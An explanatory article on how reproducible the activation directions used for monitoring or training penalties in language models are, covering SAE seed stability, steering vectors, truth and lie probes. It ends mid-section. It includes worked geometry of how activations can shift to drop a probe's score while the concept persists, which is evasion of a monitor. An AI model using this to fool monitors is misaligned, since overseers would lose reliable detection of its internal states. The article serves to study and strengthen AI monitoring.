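# Can a monitor or training penalty rely on a single extracted direction when other runs would have found a different one?

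## What is an extracted direction, and how can it depend on the seed?

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and converts the result into a prediction of the next word. Researchers can read the numbers between layers, and they have found that many concepts, from the sentiment of a film review to the harmful intent of a request, correspond at least roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers. They have built detectors that measure how far the model's internal state lies along such a direction. Finding the direction requires a separate computation, with its own data and often a random starting point. A second run does not always find the same direction, which matters to anyone who uses the direction from one run to monitor or train a model.

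### Activations, scores and thresholds

Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, the model computes one vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called an activation. Each activation has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use because studying it takes little compute. Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic.

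Suppose the activation at some token is (4, 2, 5) and the direction for the concept is (0.6, 0.8, 0), a vector of length one. The activation's score is its dot product with the direction, 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 + 5 × 0 = 4. A detector compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 2.5, this activation sets off the detector, but an activation of (1, 1, 5), which scores 1.4, does not. Changing the last entry from 5 to 500 would not affect either score, because a change at right angles to the direction never alters the score.

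A text has many tokens, so a detector also needs a rule for combining their scores, such as taking the average or the maximum. Someone then has to choose the threshold, which means deciding how many false positives (harmless texts it flags) to accept in return for fewer false negatives (harmful texts it misses). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind chose the threshold for detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. They picked the one with the lowest weighted error on a validation set, counting a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a false negative because real attacks are very rare.

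Researchers often report a detector's quality without fixing a threshold. They usually report AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can make them look more useful than they are. For example, a detector that scores 5% of harmless texts above every harmful one, and the other 95% below every harmful one, has an AUC of 0.95. If an operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless texts, the threshold has to fall among those high-scoring harmless texts, and the detector catches no harmful ones. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate reveals this failure. It is the share of positives that score above a threshold set so that only the chosen share of negatives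 exceeds it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection from activations, uses AUC as its main measure because it studies how separable honest and deceptive states are. It concedes that deployed lie detectors need strict false-positive limits and leaves that test to later work.

### How researchers extract a direction

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on labelled activations to detect a concept. Alain and Bengio proposed linear probes to follow class information through a network's layers, and in 2018 Kim and colleagues extended the idea to any concept for which someone can collect examples, as Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke recount in *Probing the Probes* (2025). The standard linear probe is a logistic regression. For an activation *a* it computes the probability

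p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

and training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* until *p* is high for examples with the concept and low for the rest. Geometrically, *w* stands at right angles to the plane that best separates the two groups. Dividing *w* by its length gives the direction.

The difference of means needs no training. It is the average activation of the examples with the concept minus the average activation of those without it. If the averages are (3, 4, 5) and (0, 0, 5), the difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing by its length of 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the example above. The two methods can give different directions on the same data, because a difference of means depends only on the groups' averages, whereas a logistic regression also depends on their spread. If the first coordinate varies widely inside both groups, the regression will rely more on the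 second.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a network with two parts, and its task is to rebuild activations from a few active units of a large dictionary. The encoder computes a list of unit activations *z* from the model's activation *a*, and the decoder turns *z* back into an approximation *â*:

z = f(W_enc a + b_enc),  â = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training minimises the squared distance between *a* and *â*. The outputs of *f* are never negative, and a sparsity rule keeps most entries of *z* at zero. For example, an L1 rule penalises total activation, TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the others to zero, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each unit. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent, and its column of W_dec is its decoder vector. Scaling that vector to length one gives the latent's direction. The main experiments in *Unstable Features, Reproducible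 Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 latents for GPT-2 activations, with 64 active on any one token.

Researchers wait until after training to look for a latent that tracks the concept of interest, for example by reading the texts on which it is active. How strongly a latent activates depends on the encoder and the sparsity rule, so it differs from the activation's score along the decoder vector, although the two usually rise together.

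### Monitoring, penalising and ablating

Monitoring is the simplest use of a direction, and it doesn't change the model. An operator reads the score while the model runs and acts when the score passes the threshold. The model has already computed the activations, so scoring them adds very little computation. Work by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

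Penalising feeds the score back into training. A penalty is a term in the training objective that raises the model's loss, or lowers its reward, when the detector fires. In the simplest form,

total loss = task loss + λ × score,

where λ sets the strength. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used a toxicity probe in this general spirit, in supervised fine-tuning and in a preference-based method that trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. The hope is that the behaviour goes away along with the score. The danger is evasion, in which the score falls and the behaviour continues. A linear score makes the danger easy to picture: its gradient with respect to the activation is the direction itself, so the penalty pushes the activation along that one line and exerts no push across it. To find out which outcome they got, researchers need a second measurement. Some use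 a held-out detector, built before training and kept out of the training signal. Others use a retrained probe, which they fit afresh to the changed model's activations.

Ablating a direction removes the activation's component along it while the model runs. For the activation (4, 2, 5), with its score of 4, the calculation is (4, 2, 5) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.6, −1.2, 5), and the new score is zero. Researchers mostly do this to learn whether the model uses a direction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reports that ablating a sentiment direction removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews, so the direction carried much, but not all, of what the model needed for the task.

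### What changes from one run to the next

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights or the order of the data. Whether the seed affects an extracted direction depends first on the method used to extract it.

A difference of means has no initialisation, so the same examples at the same layer give the same vector every time. Logistic regression comes close to this if the objective includes L2 regularisation, a penalty proportional to the squared length of *w*. The loss then has a single minimum, which any solver that runs to completion will reach from any starting point. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) builds its analysis on this unique optimum.

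Without the L2 term the guarantee can fail. Activations often have many more entries than there are labelled examples, and a plane can then usually separate the two groups perfectly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes for 148 visual concepts in an image classifier, with 50 positive and 50 negative images each, and all 148 training sets were perfectly separable. Once *w* separates the groups, lengthening it always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit and no finite optimum exists. The resulting direction then depends on the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent tends towards the plane with the widest margin between the groups, while Adam can settle on a noticeably different one. A run that stops early may also keep some trace of its initial weights.

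Initial weights matter more for SAEs, whose loss is not convex. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, attribute the seed-dependence they observed to the loss's many local optima. Some of these optima differ only in how the latents are numbered, which is harmless. Others are different dictionaries that reconstruct the activations about equally well, and a latent from one may have no close counterpart in another. Nonlinear probes, which put a small neural network between the activation and the score, also have many local optima. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 seeds and saw high variance between initialisations, particularly for the nonlinear designs.

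| Method | Choices and data that shape the result | Do initial weights matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Labelled examples, layer | No |
| Logistic regression with L2 | Labelled examples, layer, strength of the L2 term | No, if the solver finishes |
| Logistic regression without L2, separable data | The same examples and layer, plus optimiser and stopping point | Possibly |
| Nonlinear probe | Labelled examples, layer, design of the probe | Yes |
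| SAE latent | Unlabelled text, layer, dictionary size, sparsity rule | Yes |

Any method that uses labels can produce a different direction when the labelled sample changes, even if the method has a single optimum. Wenkmann and Garreau measured this effect by holding the examples of a concept fixed and repeatedly redrawing the random examples they were compared with. Across images, tables, text and models that combine images with text, the variance of the direction fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so ten times as many examples reduced the typical displacement to about a third. This result doesn't cover variation in the concept examples, which are usually scarcer, and a fresh set of them would move the direction again, however large N is.

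Experiments differ in what the seed controls, which makes their results harder to compare. Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order, so the runs differed only in their initial weights, and Gerasimov and colleagues did the same. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), one seed set both the initial weights and the data samples.

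All of this assumes that researchers extract directions repeatedly from one frozen model, whose weights stay fixed. If the model is trained again from another seed, the coordinates of its activations may not correspond to those of the old model, so a cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other has no clear meaning without a map between the two spaces. An operator who monitors or fine-tunes a particular model already has its weights, so the variation that matters to them comes mainly from the extractor's seed and the sample of labelled data. The model's own seed matters mainly for whether a finding carries over to other models.

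### How to read a cosine

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For vectors of length one, it is their dot product.

Unlike in two or three dimensions, two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. To find the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in *d* dimensions, we can rotate the space so that the fixed direction lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first entry of the random unit vector. The squares of the vector's *d* entries add up to 1 and every entry has the same distribution, so each square averages 1/*d*. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*d*, which is about 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. *Distributions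 of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proves that in high dimensions nearly all pairs of random directions are close to perpendicular, and that the deviations follow a bell curve whose width shrinks as 1/√*d*.

A cosine of 0.7 in 768 dimensions is thus about 19 standard deviations from chance. It is still far from chance when it is the best match out of many candidates. For two random dictionaries of 16,384 directions each, the limit law that Cai and colleagues derived predicts that the closest pair among all the directions has a cosine of only about 0.2.

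Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. Slightly more than half of the squared length of each is perpendicular to the other, and so contributes nothing to a score computed along the other. SAE studies commonly use 0.7 as the cut-off for a match. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, count a latent as having reappeared in another run if some latent there has a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Even a stable latent can therefore reappear about 45 degrees from its original direction.

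Directions can also agree much more closely than that. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the sentiment directions from logistic regression and difference of means. A random direction had cosine similarities of 0.005 to 0.024 with the directions from their five methods.

Two directions from the same network's activations can easily be more similar than chance, because concepts that occur together produce overlapping activations. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a cosine of 0.44 between their probes for sinks and for toilets. They also trained probes without any images of the target concept, using as positives only images that an ordinary probe had mistaken for it. These misdirected probes had an average cosine of 0.62 with the ordinary ones and classified the concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.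 Two directions can therefore have a cosine far above chance because both detect something correlated with the concept, such as the kind of room where sinks tend to appear.

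## How much do directions from different runs differ?

The largest measured differences come from SAEs. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth feedforward block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The SAEs differed only in their initial weights, but 42% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other. The share was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a Meta model fifty times the size of Pythia 160M.

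Each run numbers its latents differently, so Paulo and Belrose paired latents across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every latent exactly one partner and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

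Most of the latents that failed this test also failed it against further runs. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in a given run, only about 1% (0.58 to the eighth power) would be missing from all eight, so latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear.

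Some unmatched latents have a clear meaning. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation had a detection score of 0.865, a measure of how well a language model can use the explanation to predict which texts activate the latent. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and was active on short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher looking for legal citations would have found a good latent in one SAE and might have found none in the other.

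The SAE's design and training also affect agreement. On Pythia, larger dictionaries and more active latents per token lowered the fraction of shared latents, while longer training raised it. SAEs that combine an L1 penalty with ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies found that ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their latents, although their dictionaries were smaller.

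### Stable and unstable latents

Nine runs give only a rough idea of how often any particular latent reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs to estimate this for each latent separately. They used activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small and trained each SAE on a billion tokens of web text. One SAE served as the anchor, and for each of its latents they calculated a reappearance probability:

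p̂ = (number of other runs containing a latent with cosine ≥ 0.7) / 95.

By this measure, 52.2% of latents were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 91 of the other runs, and 9.8% were unstable, meaning they had a match in at most 4. In a separate comparison across models, the same researchers report 44.7% and 8.0% for what appears to be the same configuration, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

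The average of p̂ was about 0.75, so a latent picked at random had roughly a three in four chance of a match in another run. This average, rather than the share of stable latents, is the figure to compare with the 42% and 30% above. Part of the gap may come from a more lenient test, since Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors. They also allowed several latents to have the same match, but one-to-one pairing with the Hungarian algorithm produced almost the same set of matched latents. Different models, layers and dictionary sizes could account for the rest of the gap.

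More training doesn't remove the instability. As the training budget rose from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at around 8%. The stable share was still growing slowly at the end.

Changing the type of SAE had a larger effect. The table gives some of the results for layer 7 of GPT-2, all from SAEs with 16,384 latents. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures.

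| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents, but they left about one and a half times as much variance unexplained as TopK SAEs with a similar number of active latents. JumpReLU looks like a better compromise. It matched the best TopK explained variance in the table with about a third as many unstable latents, although it needed more active latents per token.

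The effect of dictionary size was less regular than the results on Pythia alone suggest. At layer 4 of GPT-2, quadrupling the dictionary to 65,536 latents cut the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8%, so a small dictionary does not guarantee reproducible latents. At layer 7 of Pythia 160M, the same change raised the unstable share from 6.2% to 46.8%. Gemma-2 2B, the largest model in the comparison, never had more than 4.2% unstable latents, but at its layer 18 the larger dictionary reduced the stable share from 68.1% to 50.9%.

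Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, to check whether SAE training would produce stable latents from any input. The share of stable latents fell sharply, so the stable latents in the trained model reflect something it learned. Automatically written explanations of the random model's latents could still get high detection scores, which makes a convincing explanation poor evidence that a latent will turn up in another run.

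### What the unstable latents contribute

An unstable latent would matter less to an operator if the model made little use of it. To test how much GPT-2 uses stable and unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues set some of each to zero, rebuilt the activations from the remaining latents and passed the result to the model's later layers. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still barely changed the explained variance and only modestly worsened the model's next-word predictions. Removing the smaller number of stable latents worsened both much more.

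This is reassuring about latents that the model uses all the time, but less so about a monitor for rare events, because the test averages over ordinary text. A latent that was active only on requests for help with a nerve agent would hardly affect that average, however important it was for those requests. Unstable latents tend to be rare, and many of the behaviours an operator most wants to catch are also rare.

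The explanations of the latents provide some evidence about which concepts are at risk of being unstable. Among latents with good explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of explanations for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent was active on words that begin with "Tor", while a typical stable one was active on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy from their explanations alone. These results are mildly encouraging because deception and harmful intent have more in common with an expression of purpose than with a string of letters. But the experiment didn't include a separate analysis of safety-related latents, and a latent with a good explanation based on meaning can still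 be unstable.

### How a subspace can recur when its latents do not

Two runs can learn different individual latents that together cover the same part of the activation space. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the unstable decoder vectors, which is roughly the number of dimensions they fill. It was about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (59–65%), compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable latents. A subspace fitted to one run's unstable latents also captured nearly as much of the variation in another run's unstable latents as one fitted to them directly.

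Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a random 450-dimensional subspace contains about 59% of the squared length of a typical vector in 768 dimensions. The size of the subspace also limits its use for monitoring, because a detector that covered all of it would cover more than half the dimensions of the activation space.

To show how such a pattern could arise, the researchers built an artificial dataset in which they knew the true features. There were 100 features in a space of 32 dimensions, arranged as the rows of a matrix

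W = [D; UV].

*D* contains 80 features that point in generic directions. Another 20 features are the rows of *UV*, where *U* is 20 × 2 and *V* is 2 × 32, so each is a combination of the same two vectors and all 20 lie in one plane. The researchers generated each artificial activation by adding up 8 random features, then trained TopK SAEs from several seeds on these activations.

The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, and latents matched them poorly. Yet the subspaces that different runs assigned to these features were clearly more similar than expected by chance.

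A simplified case makes the reason visible. Suppose that run A represents the plane with three latents, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and run B uses latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane from at most two latents with positive activations. For the point (1, 0), run A needs only its latent at 0°, with an activation of 1. Run B uses its latents at 60° and 300°, each with an activation of 1:

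(0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0).

Both reconstructions are exact. But each latent in run A is 60° from its nearest neighbours in run B, a cosine of 0.5, so no latent in either run has a match at the 0.7 threshold. Run A represents the point (1, 0) more sparsely than run B does, and the reverse is true for a point at 60°. If the data are spread evenly around the plane, neither dictionary is better overall, and which one training finds depends on the initial weights.

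The difference would matter for a detector. If the concept of interest lies at 0°, run A has a latent for it. Run B's latent at 60° has an activation of 1 for the concept, and also for points of the same length at 60° and 120°, so a detector using only that latent couldn't distinguish the three.

The SAEs in the experiment were more complicated than this. A latent lying in a plane would match any other in that plane within about 46° on either side, so with twenty latents there, matches would be almost unavoidable. A reappearance probability of 0.25 suggests that each run placed only a few latents in the plane, or that the latents also had components outside it. Gerasimov and colleagues claim only that the mechanism is sufficient to produce unstable latents, not that it accounts for every unstable latent in a real model.

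### Directions from labelled examples

The reproducibility of a difference of means depends on the examples used to compute it. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how quickly the direction stabilizes as the number of examples grows. The paper studies steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Braun computed them as differences of means at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behaviour and personality of language models.

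For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of examples, each with one answer that matched the behaviour and one that didn't. He then drew 25 random subsets at each size, from 15 to 150 pairs, and compared their vectors with the reference. For most datasets, cosine similarity with the reference was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

These figures overstate how closely two independent samples would agree, because the 500 pairs include the subset. We can estimate the size of the effect. Let *v* be the variance of the individual differences, summed over all dimensions and divided by the squared length of their true mean. If the sampling errors are independent and nearly perpendicular to the mean, as one would expect in a high-dimensional space, the two cosines are approximately

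subset of *n* pairs against all 500: √[(1 + v/500) / (1 + v/n)]

two separate samples of *n* pairs: 1 / (1 + v/n).

A cosine of 0.9 for a subset of 100 implies that *v* is about 31. Directions from two separate samples of 100 would then have a cosine of about 0.76. This estimate is for a dataset that only just reached 0.9, and separate samples would agree more closely in datasets with higher cosines. A cosine of 0.76 is a much closer match than an unstable latent usually has, but the directions are less alike than the 0.9 suggests. The direction settled faster for behaviours whose individual pairs pointed the same way, and steering changed those behaviours most reliably.

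Changing how the examples were written changed the direction much more. Braun compared seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a ready-made answer. Cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) for the most dissimilar formats to 0.86 for closely related ones. One plausible reason is that a model about to give an answer is doing something different from a model that has just read one. The vectors nevertheless had similar average effects on behaviour, and for many pairs of formats, much the same datasets were easy to steer.

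Work on combining SAE latents shows the same sensitivity to examples. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) built steering vectors from latents at several layers. The method looks for pairs of latents in successive layers that are active on the same text and have similar decoder directions, and keeps the pairs that are more common in examples of the behaviour than in contrasting examples. It then averages the decoder vectors of the chosen latents at each layer.

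The researchers drew the examples twice for Gemma-2 2B and compared the results. For toxicity, the steering vectors had an average cosine of 0.90, and the overlap between the two sets of latent pairs (the pairs in both sets as a share of the pairs in either) was 77%. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the cosine was 0.97 although the overlap was only 58%. Averaging explains how the vectors could be so similar when the sets of latent pairs differed more, since replacing a few latents out of many changes the mean only slightly.

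Other comparisons in the same work were less favourable. Saadatinia and colleagues found average cosines between vectors from newly split data and those from their original split of 0.83 for toxicity and 0.77 for sycophancy. Replacing the contrasting examples with unrelated web or encyclopedia text lowered the averages to 0.60–0.65 for toxicity and 0.33–0.35 for sycophancy, and the resulting sycophancy vectors no longer affected the behaviour.

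None of these comparisons tests the effect of the SAE's seed, because the researchers used the same public SAEs each time, from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. The company's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Retraining the SAEs from new seeds could change the available latents, and therefore the averages, but we can't infer by how much from redrawing the examples.

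A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that its direction is the only one that would work, or even that the model uses it. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained linear probes on a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating an internal state. The probes detected violations of the rules of Sudoku with about 88% accuracy, yet ablating their directions harmed the network's solutions no more than ablating random directions did. If the relevant information is spread across many directions, several probes could be about equally accurate but have different directions. Testing whether a probe's direction is reproducible therefore requires comparing the directions themselves.

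### Which directions an operator can expect to find again

The most reproducible directions come from a fixed set of labelled examples and a method with a single solution, such as a difference of means. A few hundred new examples of the same kind should give a similar direction, but a new prompt format or a different type of contrasting example may not. SAE latents range from those that appear in almost every run to those that appear in almost none, and an operator can't tell from a single run where a given latent falls. The latent's explanation is a clue, but the direct test is to train more SAEs and check whether the latent reappears.

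Raising the cosine threshold above 0.7 lowers the share of latents counted as stable for every type of SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, but it doesn't change the ranking of the types. They also compared only decoder vectors, although a latent's activation depends on its encoder. This is less of a concern because Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder similarities usually rise and fall together.

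The evidence is weaker for large commercial models, because the study with 96 seeds used GPT-2 small and the largest model in any of these seed comparisons had 8 billion parameters. The available trends with model size also conflict. Llama 3 8B had fewer shared latents than the smaller models that Paulo and Belrose examined. But when Gerasimov and colleagues compared layers at similar depth, Gemma-2 2B had fewer unstable latents than GPT-2 at every layer and dictionary size.

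A low cosine also doesn't show that two directions would behave differently in use. Braun found nearly perpendicular steering vectors with similar average effects. Their effects on individual examples agreed much less, and were negatively correlated for some pairs of formats.

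## When can a concept be present while one run's direction misses it?

Two runs may return directions that have a cosine of 0.5 but both detect a concept well on test data. The directions may be imprecise estimates of one signal, different descriptions of one subspace, or two signals that usually occur together. These cases have different consequences for a detector, so good test results for both directions don't make them equivalent.

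### Noisy estimates, alternative bases and separate carriers

If the model represents the concept along a single direction, each run returns that direction plus some error. Assume that two runs' errors are equally large and perpendicular to each other and to the true direction. If the two estimates then have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, each has a cosine of √0.5, or about 0.71, with the true direction. Their average has a cosine of 0.82 with it, so averaging improves the estimate, as does collecting more labelled examples. The differences of means that Braun computed from samples of one dataset seem to behave this way. Noisy estimates miss different examples, but mostly borderline ones, and a change that removes the concept's signal lowers the scores from both estimates.

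A concept can also occupy a plane or a larger subspace, and each run may describe that subspace with different directions, as in the synthetic dataset of Gerasimov and colleagues. Averaging the directions is then wrong because they can cancel out, as three directions at 0°, 120° and 240° in a plane do. A detector should instead cover the whole subspace. If two perpendicular directions in a plane give scores s₁ and s₂, the activation's component in the plane has length √(s₁² + s₂²). This length is the same whichever perpendicular pair a run returns. It shows that something in the plane is active, but not which concept if several share the plane.

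Third, the model may represent the concept through separate signals that agree on the training examples but can disagree elsewhere. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a clear case in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained linear probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, so they scored nearly every false statement above nearly every true one.

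Two directions account for this result. One tracks truth regardless of wording, while the other tracks truth in affirmative statements and reverses in negated ones. They agree on every affirmative statement, so the training examples can't distinguish them. The direction that reverses is much stronger in early layers. At layer 7 it explains about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with about 10% for the general direction. The general direction dominates by the middle layers, and probes trained there work on both kinds of statement. Testing an early-layer probe only on affirmative statements would not reveal that it fails on negated ones.

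Lie detection has a similar gap. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these domains worked well on the others, but did little better than chance (AUC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A single probe trained on all the domains together, including sycophantic lies, worked well on every one. A general direction therefore existed, but training on the narrower datasets had not found it.

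Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. The first five directions all worked across domains. This is weak evidence that they carry separate signals, because the procedure forces the directions to be perpendicular, and a probe that captures only part of one signal leaves the rest for the next probe to find. Better evidence is that, after removing four general directions, the researchers found directions that worked well in one domain but fell towards chance in the others.

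### How one shift affects two detectors

The cosine between two directions determines how a change in the activation affects both scores. Let u₁ and u₂ be the directions, each of length one, with cosine ρ. The shortest shift that lowers the first score by m is −m u₁, which goes straight back along the first direction. It changes the second score by

u₂ · (−m u₁) = −ρm.

To leave the second score untouched, a shift has to be perpendicular to u₂. The part of u₁ perpendicular to u₂ is u₁ − ρu₂, which has length √(1 − ρ²). The shortest suitable shift is therefore

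−m (u₁ − ρu₂) / (1 − ρ²),

and its length is m/√(1 − ρ²). Lowering both scores by m takes a shift of length m√(2/(1 + ρ)), halfway between the two directions.

| Cosine ρ | Fall in second score under the shortest shift for the first | Length of shift that leaves second score unchanged | Length of shift that lowers both by m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00m | 1.41m |
| 0.30 | 0.30m | 1.05m | 1.24m |
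| 0.50 | 0.50m | 1.15m | 1.15m |
| 0.71 | 0.71m | 1.42m | 1.08m |
| 0.90 | 0.90m | 2.29m | 1.03m |

Even when two SAE latents have a cosine of 0.71, just above the usual cut-off for counting them as a match, a shift can lower the first score without changing the second. It needs to be only 42% longer than the shortest shift that lowers the first score by the same amount. Lowering both scores by that amount takes a shift only 8% longer than the shortest one.

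The table also shows why a detector similar to the first is a poor check on it. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.9, a shift only along the first direction lowers the second score by 90% as much as it lowers the first, whether or not the concept remains elsewhere in the activation. A fall in both scores would look like confirmation that the concept had gone, even though the two detectors had measured almost the same thing.

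These lengths treat every direction in activation space alike, but real activations vary far more along some directions than others. Ying and colleagues allow for this by weighting the cosine between two probes w_A and w_B by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B).

The cosine between two probe directions, weighted by the covariance of the activations, is the correlation between the two probes' scores. For example, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have an ordinary cosine of −0.28. If the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the two axes are uncorrelated, the scores have a correlation of 0.97. Ying and colleagues found that the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

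The weighted version is therefore the better predictor of whether two detectors agree on data like the test set. It is less reliable after fine-tuning, which can create variation along an axis that previously had little. In the example, a shift along the second axis raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount.

### What a flattened probe leaves behind

Suppose training removes a probe's signal completely. Activations with and without the concept have means 4 apart, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A direction that separates the means by d has an AUC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The best direction runs from one mean to the other and has an AUC of 0.998.

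A probe with a cosine of 0.8 to that direction separates the means by 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, for an AUC of 0.99. The probe is 37 degrees off, but few people would suspect this because its AUC is so close to the best possible. If fine-tuning then removes the separation along the probe and changes nothing else, the probe's AUC drops to 0.50. The means are still 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 apart at right angles to the probe, so a retrained probe can reach an AUC of Φ(2.4/√2), about 0.955.

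At a false-positive rate of 1%, the original probe caught 81% of the positives before the change and catches 1% afterwards, which is no better than chance. A retrained probe would catch 53%. The concept has become harder to read, but the original probe's results greatly understate how much of it can still be detected.

Small errors in the direction matter less, but they aren't harmless. When the direction has a cosine of 0.95 to the best one, a new probe can still reach an AUC of 0.81 after flattening the original probe. At a cosine of 0.99, the new probe reaches 0.66. A larger original distance between the means would leave more behind at every cosine.

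A retrained probe's success shows that the concept is still readable, but not why, because the probe would succeed equally well if the leftover signal were a separate carrier of the concept. Its success also doesn't show that the model still acts on the concept.

### Reading a concept and using it

The best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose a concept adds *s* to the first entry of an activation, while something unrelated adds *n* to both entries, so the activation is (s + n, n). Subtracting the second entry from the first recovers *s* exactly, so the ideal probe direction is (0.71, −0.71). But the concept moves activations only along (1, 0). The cosine between the two directions is 0.71, and more data would not bring them closer.

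The probe in this example is perfect, but its score is easy to change without removing the concept. Adding *s* to the second entry makes the score zero and leaves the concept's contribution to the first entry intact. If later layers use only the first entry, the model's behaviour stays the same.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the gap between reading and steering in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a series of directions, starting from a difference of means and correcting more and more strongly for the variation within each class. The same correction turns (1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71) in the example. They tested each direction as a probe and as a steering vector, setting the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

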